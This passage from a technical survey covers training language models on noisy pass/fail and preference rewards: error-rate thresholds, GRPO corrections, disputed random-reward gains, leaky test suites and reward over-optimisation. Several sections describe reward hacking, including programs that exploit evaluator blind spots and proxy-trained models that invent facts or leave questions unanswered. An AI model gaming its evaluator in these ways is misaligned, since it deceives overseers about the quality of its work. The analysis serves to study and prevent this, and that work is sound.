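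*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work by Mandal and colleagues on data collected in advance, where a fixed share of the comparisons may be corrupted. Their method combines robust estimation with pessimism, and its guarantees also depend on coverage.

### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model describes a single evaluator with a single reward function who sometimes picks the worse output. Pooled answers from many people may not fit this description. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The short answer wins 60% of comparisons, so the fitted rewards differ by only 0.41, which implies that the two answers are nearly equal even though no rater thinks so. Collecting more comparisons only makes the designer more confident in the 0.41.

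The fitted reward can also order two answers differently from the raters' average reward. Suppose the 60% value the short answer 3 points more than the detailed one, while the 40% value the detailed answer 10 points more. Averaged over all raters, the detailed answer is better by 2.2 points. But each group chooses its favourite almost every time, so the short answer wins 57% of comparisons and gets the higher fitted reward. This would happen even if every rater followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

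To check whether raters disagree because of noise or because they have opposing tastes, a designer can ask each rater the same question twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer. If every rater independently chose the short answer 60% of the time, they would repeat their first choice in 52% of cases, whereas raters with fixed opposing tastes would repeat it every time. A designer who finds groups with opposing tastes can fit a separate reward to each one, but must then decide how much weight each group should have, which the comparisons can't determine.

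Disagreement among raters can also produce cycles. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts that raters will split evenly on each pair. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which people's preferences were intransitive.

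For such cases, they replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, a policy that may choose at random and wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. In the example, it gives each answer a third of the time. If preferences depend only on how an episode ends, a designer can find the von Neumann winner by training two copies of the system against each other and rewarding whichever copy the evaluator prefers. This approach assumes only that the chance that the evaluator prefers one episode to another stays fixed. But it ignores how strongly people feel, and it always chooses the short answer over the detailed one.

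A rater's choices may also depend on what they expect the system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers raters who judge an action by what a perfect agent could achieve after taking it. Suppose a coding agent can either start an ambitious rewrite or make a small repair. A rater who imagines a perfect programmer may prefer the rewrite, even though the actual agent would probably break the program. The paper shows that training on such labels can produce catastrophically bad policies, and it bounds the loss in terms of how much the rater's beliefs about the agent's abilities differ from what the trained agent can do.

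## Policy training on noisy pass/fail rewards

When an evaluator can pass or fail every attempt, a designer doesn't need to fit a reward model and can train the policy on the verdicts directly. GRPO, the algorithm from the Python example, does this by standardising the rewards within each group of $G$ answers to a prompt. It uses the resulting advantages $A_i$ to change the model's weights $\theta$ by

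$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th answer and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient term is the direction in which the answer's probability rises fastest. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

If all the answers in a group get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. One false verdict can therefore cause an update when a perfect evaluator would have caused none. Suppose all eight answers are correct but the evaluator fails one. The other seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the failed one gets −2.65, so the update moves the model away from a correct answer. If the errors are random, the evaluator will probably fail a different correct answer next time, and the effects of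 these updates tend to cancel out.

### Why the sign of J decides the direction

*Rate or Fate?* calculates what is left after the cancellation. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a particular prompt. The pass rate and the standard deviation of the verdicts are then

$$q = \text{TPR} - J\,p, \qquad s(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

In a large group, the average advantage is $(\text{TPR} - q)/s$ for a good answer and $(\text{FPR} - q)/s$ for a bad one. The average advantage is therefore $J/s$ higher for a good answer than for a bad one.

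To turn this into a change in $p$, write $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ is a number that training adjusts. A bad answer with advantage $A$ changes $z$ in proportion to $A(1-p)$, and a good one in proportion to $-Ap$. Averaging over both kinds of answer gives a change of $-p(1-p)J/s$. Since $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of change in $z$, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2.$$

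Everything on the right side of the equation except $J$ is positive, so the share of bad answers shrinks if $J$ is above 0 and grows if $J$ is below 0. At $J = 0$, the equation predicts no systematic change, so any change is due to chance.

The table shows training under three evaluators, starting from a model that gets half its answers wrong. The first evaluator is perfect. The second has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, so $J$ is 0.7. The third has a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.6, so $J$ is −0.1. Time is in units of $1/\eta$.

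| Time | Bad answers, perfect evaluator | Bad answers, $J = 0.7$ | Pass rate, $J = 0.7$ | Bad answers, $J = -0.1$ | Pass rate, $J = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 28% | 33% | 67% | 53% | 55% |
| 10 | 4% | 8% | 85% | 62% | 56% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 1% | 89% | 87% | 59% |

The pass rate rises in both noisy cases, even though the model gets worse in one of them, so a designer who watches only the training reward would think the model was improving in both.

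The paper claims that noise changes the rate of learning but not the final result, as long as $J$ is positive. It estimates that training slows down by a factor of about $1/J$, which is 1.4 for the second evaluator. This seems too optimistic for the last stretch of training. By the full equation, reducing bad answers to 10% takes about 1.5 times as long as with a perfect evaluator, and reducing them to 1% takes about 2.6 times as long. When only 5% of answers are bad, 70% of the answers this evaluator fails are actually good, so a fail is weak evidence that an answer should be avoided.

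### A test with artificial noise

To test the prediction, *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. A program checked each answer against tests, and the experimenters flipped its verdicts at random at chosen rates. Training ran for 1,410 steps with groups of eight, and each setting had five runs. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

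| $J$ | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the paper leaves open whether noisy training eventually reaches the same result as training without noise.

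The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 differ because false passes hurt more than false fails. The term $s(p)$ explains this better than the paper's own explanation does. While most answers are bad, an evaluator with no false passes rarely passes anything, so $s$ is small and each true pass gets a large advantage. For a model that starts at 12.8%, the equation predicts an initial speed of 52% of the noise-free speed with only false fails and 23% with only false passes. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the noise-free gain. The paper links the difference to how fast errors vanish late in training, but that part of the theory predicts the opposite order.

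The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is much larger than the equation predicts. If we treat the validation average as a single prompt, the predicted loss with this evaluator is less than half a point in the time that a perfect one adds eight. As a possible cause, the paper suggests that a deteriorating model may write longer answers. The software gives zero reward to any answer that exceeds the length limit, so longer answers would add false fails and lower $J$ further.

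### What the threshold assumes

The derivation sorts answers into a few recurring approaches, or modes, each either good or bad. It also treats each prompt as a separate problem, although a real update for one prompt changes the model's answers to others. The update steps must be small, and the model must sometimes produce a good answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

When there are several good modes, the equations predict that the most common one at the start eventually crowds out the rest, so the model loses variety even with a perfect evaluator. A KL penalty keeps the share of bad answers from reaching 0 or 1. The share settles below the original model's level if $J$ is positive and above it if $J$ is negative, so the penalty can limit the damage from a misleading evaluator but can't reverse it.

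The most restrictive assumption is that all bad answers pass equally often. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and pass 90% of the time, 40% are bad and always fail, and 10% are bad and always pass. The FPR is 20%, so $J$ is 0.7 and training looks safe. But the bad answers that always pass have the highest average advantage. As training removes the bad answers that always fail, the FPR rises towards 100% and $J$ falls towards −0.1, even though the pass rate for each kind of answer stays the same.

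### Corrections that standardisation cancels

The surrogate reward is one of two corrections that Cai and colleagues build into GRPO. They call it the backward correction. It has the form $u_i = aV_i + b$, where $V_i$ is the verdict and $a = 1/J$. If $a$ is positive, the group's mean reward becomes $a\bar{V} + b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a$ times as large, so the advantage is

$$\frac{(aV_i + b) - (a\bar{V} + b)}{a\,\text{std}(V) + \epsilon} = \frac{V_i - \bar{V}}{\text{std}(V) + \epsilon/a}.$$

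Apart from the tiny $\epsilon$, this is the uncorrected advantage, so the correction has almost no effect under ordinary GRPO. The same is true of any fixed affine correction (a stretch and a shift) with a positive $a$. If $J$ is negative, $a$ is negative too, and the correction reverses the signs of the advantages. A designer who knows that an evaluator is worse than chance can therefore still correct for it under full standardisation.

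To avoid this cancellation, Cai and colleagues replace the group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing number.

Their forward correction works on the update directly. It multiplies an answer's gradient by $1-\text{TPR}$ if the answer passes and by $-\text{TPR}$ if it fails, by default without subtracting a group mean. For a good answer, the average multiplier is

$$\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR}) - (1-\text{TPR})\,\text{TPR} = 0,$$

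and for a bad answer it is $-J$. Good answers are left alone on average, and bad ones become less likely. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, a pass gets a weight of 0.2 and a fail gets −0.8, so a bad answer averages −0.7. The designer needs to know only the TPR, and nothing has to be divided by a small $J$.

Like the backward correction, the forward correction leaves the direction of the average update unchanged as long as the error rates are fixed, because it only subtracts a constant from each verdict. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix and attribute the forward correction's effect to finite batches, the KL penalty and other details of GRPO. For example, when all eight answers pass, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction gives every answer a positive weight.

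### How the corrected runs performed

Cai and colleagues trained four small models on the DeepScaleR collection of math problems and tested them on six math benchmarks. With artificial noise (a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.8), both corrections beat uncorrected training and did nearly as well as training with error-free rewards.

The experiments on naturally occurring errors used the rule-based checker described earlier. TinyV, a small judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecked some of the checker's rejections. In the "appeals" runs, these rechecks were used only to change rewards. The final column adds the forward correction, with the TPR estimated from the same rechecks. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

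| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Judge model only | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The corrected runs beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But when models got eight attempts at each problem, the corrected runs were ahead for two models and behind for the other two. Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also passed some wrong answers. Using a judge model for all rewards left Llama worse than it was before training.

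It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from correcting for noise, because no uncorrected run skips the division by the group's standard deviation, as the corrected runs do. When false fails depended on the answer's format, uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the corrected runs reached 31.2% and 31.9%. $J$ was between 0.35 and 0.75 for every format, so according to the theory, the uncorrected run should have improved too. In another comparison, uncorrected noisy training lowered Llama's score on a set of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. These drops look more like the result of unstable training than of slow learning, and the corrections may have helped mainly by making training more stable.

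### Flipped rewards

A much noisier experiment found far less damage. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% for clean rewards. Flipping 40% of the rewards gave a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, so $J$ was 0.2 and the theory predicts improvement.

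The theory also predicts slow improvement. If the model started at the same 5% accuracy on the training problems, the equation gives an initial speed of about one eleventh of the noise-free speed. Yet Lv and colleagues report rapid convergence. In another run, they rewarded the model for phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers, and accuracy still peaked above 70%. Most of the gain in this set-up therefore seems to come from training the model to use abilities it already had, which takes very little information about correctness. The result is weaker evidence that a model can acquire a new skill from rewards that are wrong 40% of the time.

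### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the reward's information about correctness in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
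| Agreement with an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Assigned at random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The model gained more than 20 points when trained on a random reward, and also when trained on a reward for matching an incorrect label. But a random reward has a $J$ of 0, so the model should not have improved. A reward for matching an incorrect label has a negative $J$, because correct answers never earn it, so the model should have got worse.

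*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a part of GRPO that the $J$ analysis leaves out because it has little effect when steps are small. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the policy from changing too much, it stops pushing a word's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%. For a word with a probability of 90%, the lower limit is 72%, but the upper limit would be 108%, which a probability can't reach. Clipping can therefore block some of the downward pushes on this word but none of the upward ones. For a word with a probability of 5%, both limits (4% and 6%) can be reached, so clipping can block pushes in either direction. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the net effect of clipping is to make likely words more likely.

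Qwen2.5-Math models often write out a solution as code without running it. Shao and colleagues found that training with spurious rewards raised the frequency of this behavior from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help the Llama3 and OLMo2 model families.

### Disputes over the random-reward gains

Researchers have since offered other explanations. One, proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark during its original training. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the main evidence, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also notes that methods with large reported gains for Qwen2.5 from noisy or random rewards fail to transfer to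 Llama or OLMo.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi, its two main objections are that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal and that gains also appear on models outside the Qwen family. The paper finds that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that greater predictability alone isn't enough to improve accuracy. It argues that its training data is uncontaminated because none of the data sets appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This is fairly weak evidence, since such lists can be incomplete.

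Two other results suggest that neither the Qwen family nor its coding habit is the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two types of task, Operation and Counterfactual. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random strings of text and assigned rewards by coin toss. In one condition, an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random text, and in the other there was no instruction. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and the pattern held for OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models can't have recognised the random training questions, but they could have seen the test questions before.

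The original models' reported scores are also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat the original model's accuracy when its prompt includes a few worked examples. If a paper understates the original model's accuracy, part of the apparent gain may come only from the model learning to answer in the expected format.

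Zhu and Kang (2026) make the broadest objection in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, arguing that claims of robustness to noise relied on contaminated data sets and that truly noisy data significantly lowers reasoning performance. In *Rate or Fate?*, the run with a $J$ of 0 gave Qwen2.5-3B rewards no more informative than a coin toss, and the model gained only 0.6 points on programming problems. Large gains from uninformative rewards therefore depend on the model and the benchmark, and they don't show that an evaluator's accuracy is unimportant.

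### Training on a leaky test suite

Test suites repeat their errors, as the buggy sorting program showed. Zhang measured how such errors affect training by comparing two groups of runs that differed only in the tests that set the reward. The "leaky" runs used the original MBPP tests, and the "hardened" runs replaced them with the much larger set of extra tests from EvalPlus. Each group had five runs of 400 steps. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

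Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main question and the criterion for answering it before collecting the data. Leaky rewards would count as acceptable if they lowered performance on 292 held-out tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points, as measured by the extra tests. For the main model, the hardened runs scored 0.20 points higher than the leaky ones, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 0.75. The upper limit was also below 1.5 for the other two models.

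The margin was generous, because training added only about two points on these tasks. Even the 0.75-point limit is more than a third of that gain. The measure also probably favoured the hardened runs, which had trained on the same kind of tests. The result rules out a large loss for small models over 400 steps, but not a loss that would matter in a longer run.

About 15% of rewarded passes in the leaky runs came from programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs for the main model and confirmed that 47.6% had real bugs, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The others failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used invalid input. The share with real bugs was 45% for the deepseek model and 63% for Llama. This part of the study was exploratory, and Zhang revised the rules for what counts as a bug several times, which lowered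 the main model's figure from 68.8% to 47.6%.

The false passes were concentrated in tasks that Zhang had identified before training. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and recorded the share that failed the extra tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. In the 77 tasks where the check had found a leak, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, against 2.1% in the other 173. The check requires no training, so a developer could use it to decide which tasks need better tests.

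### Why the leak did little measurable harm

The wrong programs that earned rewards were of the same kinds that the untrained models already produced. The share of false passes didn't grow during training, even when Zhang doubled the number of steps. On the task where false passes were most persistent, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another, so the model had not settled on one trick.

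The $J$ analysis suggests a reason. In the earlier example, the bad answers that always passed displaced good answers because the good ones failed one time in ten. If every correct program passes, as is usually the case with three simple tests, no wrong program can get a higher reward than a correct one. Wrong programs that pass then become more common only by replacing programs that fail. This also fits the tasks where every pass in Zhang's initial check was false. During training on those tasks, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed verdicts contained a truly correct program, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks. Training there mostly replaced wrong programs that failed with wrong programs that passed. This inflated the training reward by 8.4 points across all tasks but displaced few correct programs, because there were few to begin with.

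The results hint at harm on similar tasks. The hardened runs were 1.6 points ahead on the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests leak, and level on the 81 whose tests don't. Five tasks account for most of this difference, and it doesn't clearly appear in the other two models.

### Which experiments test which kind of error

An error is structured if it depends on a feature of the output other than its quality, so that a policy can earn more reward without getting better. The experiments are grouped as follows.

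| Experiment | Error in the reward | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| *Rate or Fate?* | Independent flips at fixed rates | Random |
| Cai and colleagues, artificial noise | Independent flips at fixed rates | Random |
| Lv and colleagues, flipped rewards | 40% of rewards reversed | Random |
| Shao and colleagues, random reward | No link to correctness | Random |
| Cai and colleagues, formats | More false fails in some formats | Partly structured |
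| Cai and colleagues, rule-based checker | Correct answers rejected for how they are written | Structured |
| Lv and colleagues, phrases | Reward for wording alone | Structured |
| Shao and colleagues, incorrect labels | One wrong answer per problem always passes | Structured |
| Zhang | The same wrong programs always pass | Structured |

The evidence for the $J$ threshold comes from the first row. The errors in Zhang's experiment had the structure that most concerns a designer, but the models were small and the runs short. Zhang also describes work by Egashira and colleagues (2026), who built systematic false passes into arithmetic tasks. Their results ranged from a mediocre plateau to complete collapse, and the damage depended on which wrong answers passed, not how many.

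## Errors that the trained system can find and exploit

When an evaluator's errors are structured, meaning that they depend on more than an output's quality, its error rates change as training changes the system's behaviour. If bad outputs of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of all bad outputs and pass with probability $f_k$, then

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

The false positive rate rises as training shifts the system towards the kinds of output that pass most often, as in the earlier example of bad answers that always pass.

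Suppose half of a model's programs are good, and the evaluator passes them 90% of the time. Another 49% are ordinary bad programs, which it passes 10% of the time, and the last 1% are bad programs with a flaw that it always misses. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, so a larger $1/\beta$ means stronger optimisation. The last column gives the share of good programs estimated from the pass rate and the error rates measured before training.

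| $1/\beta$ | Good programs | Pass rate | FPR | Estimated share of good programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 12% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 89% | 68% | 99% |
| 20 | 87% | 91% | 100% | 102% |
| 50 | 25% | 97% | 100% | 110% |

Training first removes the ordinary bad programs, so quality improves. Once the evaluator's false positive rate (FPR) exceeds its true positive rate (TPR), $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ is negative, and the flawed programs that the evaluator accepts start to displace good ones. The pass rate rises throughout, even while quality falls.

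More episodes help when errors are random, but they do harm when the model can exploit them, because each pass reinforces the flawed programs. A rare flaw is also more likely to appear in a longer run. A program that the model writes once in a million attempts will probably not appear in 10,000 episodes, but almost certainly will in ten million.

Theorems that assume fixed error rates no longer apply. The surrogate reward stops matching true quality on average, so a method can have low regret on the surrogate while true quality falls. In this example, the designer could at least detect the problem from the impossible estimates above 100%, but if every good program passed, the estimate could never exceed 100%.

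### How much of a higher score is real

Picking high scores also picks errors that happen to be favourable. Suppose an output's score is $S = V + X$, where the quality $V$ and the error $X$ are independent normal variables with mean zero. Then

$$E[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}\,s.$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula and a similar one for bounded errors. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality.

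For example, suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. With 10,000 outputs, the figures are 5.45 and 2.72. The score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but choosing from more outputs still improves quality.

This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger and larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The next table keeps quality normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and compares two error distributions, each with a variance of 3. The heavy-tailed one is a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

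| Score | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

When the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a moderately high score is good evidence of quality, but an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error. Selecting only the highest-scoring outputs therefore barely improves quality.

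### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, with no gain in quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their construction makes outputs with a score above some large $t$ slightly more common, so that they appear with probability $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. If the original model produced such outputs with probability $p_t$, the KL divergence is about

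$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c}{t\,p_t}.$$

Suppose $p_t = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$. The divergence is about 0.15 when $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.0003 when $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. In the second case, 99.999% of outputs are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes. With a light-tailed error such as $p_t = e^{-t}$, the same gain in reward would require a divergence of nearly 10.

Pass/fail rewards rule out this extreme case because they are bounded. But the flawed programs in the first example still took over, even though their rewards were also bounded.

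Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately normally distributed. A direct search found some high-scoring inputs, but the original model was very unlikely to produce them. Producing one 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 from the original model and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search all possible texts, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

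Light-tailed errors guarantee a gain in quality only if they are also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still break the guarantee. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the evaluator scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones, so the highest scores go mostly to mediocre outputs.

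A reward can also track quality closely before training and still lead to a bad policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces three outputs with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between reward and quality is 0.88, which would be an excellent result in a validation test. But the rare third output has the highest reward, so a policy that maximizes reward always chooses it, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

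Whether training helps at first also depends on which outputs the evaluator misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a small set of outputs. When the evaluator overrates rare outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation continues. When the largest error is on an already common output, true reward falls from the start.

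### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give a general model of such errors. An agent moves among states, and each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent observes only

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. One of their examples is an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which circled a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. In the model, the lagoon has a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. Going back for another look doesn't help, because the observation is the same each time.

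If the evaluator's errors can take any form, the agent can't learn what is good. Suppose program A receives a reward of 1 and program B a reward of 0. The evaluator may be right, or it may have reversed the two rewards, in which case B is the good program. The agent observes the same thing in both cases, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two cases add up to 1 per step. In at least one case, it therefore earns at most 1/2 per step, where an agent that knew the true rewards would earn 1. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

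An agent can do badly even if it knows that corruption is rare. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives examples with at most two corrupt states, where the observed reward differs from the true reward, in which an agent that maximises observed reward has nearly the highest possible regret. The same is true of an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward, because none of its observations reveal which states are corrupt.

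Richer data can reveal corrupted rewards by letting the agent learn about a state from other states. For example, a supervisor in a well-controlled laboratory might evaluate what a robot did in a kitchen. If at most $q$ states corrupt the observations made from them, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q = 2$, observations from five different states are enough, because at least three must be correct and the agent can take the majority value.

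The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent makes the observation, not on what it observes. This assumption fits a faulty sensor better than a persuasive wrong answer, which can mislead every judge at once.

### Choosing at random among good options

When no better data are available, Everitt and colleagues limit the damage by having the agent choose at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. This method, called quantilisation, comes from Taylor (2016).

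Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and the threshold is 0.97. The theorem assumes that high rewards are common enough for about 32 states to reach this threshold. At worst, one of the 32 is corrupt and worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least about 0.94. In general, if a fraction $x$ of states is corrupt, the right threshold limits the average regret per step to

$$1 - (1-\sqrt{x})^2.$$

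This is 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are. An agent that always chose the highest observed reward could end up in a corrupt state every time.

Good programs are extremely rare among all possible texts, so a language model would instead have to choose from outputs that the original model already tends to write. If it chose at random from the top 1% of these by score, no output could become more than 100 times as likely as before. The KL penalty sets no such limit, and in the heavy-tailed example with $t = 1{,}000$, the extreme outputs became ten million times as likely.

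### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward but lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this effect, using a reward model of six billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its "gold" score as true quality and used its choices to train proxy reward models of three million to three billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs.

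The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves that fitted the change in gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the penalty weight. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

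Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models and more comparison data reduced over-optimisation. Policy size made little difference, although they tried only two sizes. Independent normal errors in the proxy can't explain a falling gold score, because quality would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data.

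*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits it.

### Newer measurements

Some recent experiments show the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In a run on medical questions, the gold score on questions from another source peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

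In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning got worse almost immediately. Its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. That sample is small, but on a larger set of 320 examples, accuracy was 43 points lower after training than before. The answers had meanwhile gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, so a limit on divergence would have had to be very tight to prevent the decline. (If this figure is an average per token, the divergence for a whole answer is larger.)

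Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau instead of a fall. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxies from the same two families for 600 steps and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. To measure how much of the proxy's gain was unsupported, they calculated

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}},$$

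with both scores on a common scale. By the end, this was between 41% and 66%. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so most of the early gain was real and nearly all of the late gain was not. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and the gold score did fall slightly in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

The models' behaviour after training depended on which errors the proxy rewarded. The Qwen proxy gave higher rewards to confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama proxy preferred answers that explained how to look something up, and models trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

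Neither proxy penalised models for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, but neither rewarded this more than giving a correct answer, and the behaviour didn't become more common. This fits the leaky-suite result, where wrong programs could earn no more than correct ones. An error seems to be much more dangerous if it makes a bad output score higher than a good one, rather than the same.

### Scorer-directed behaviour in 2026

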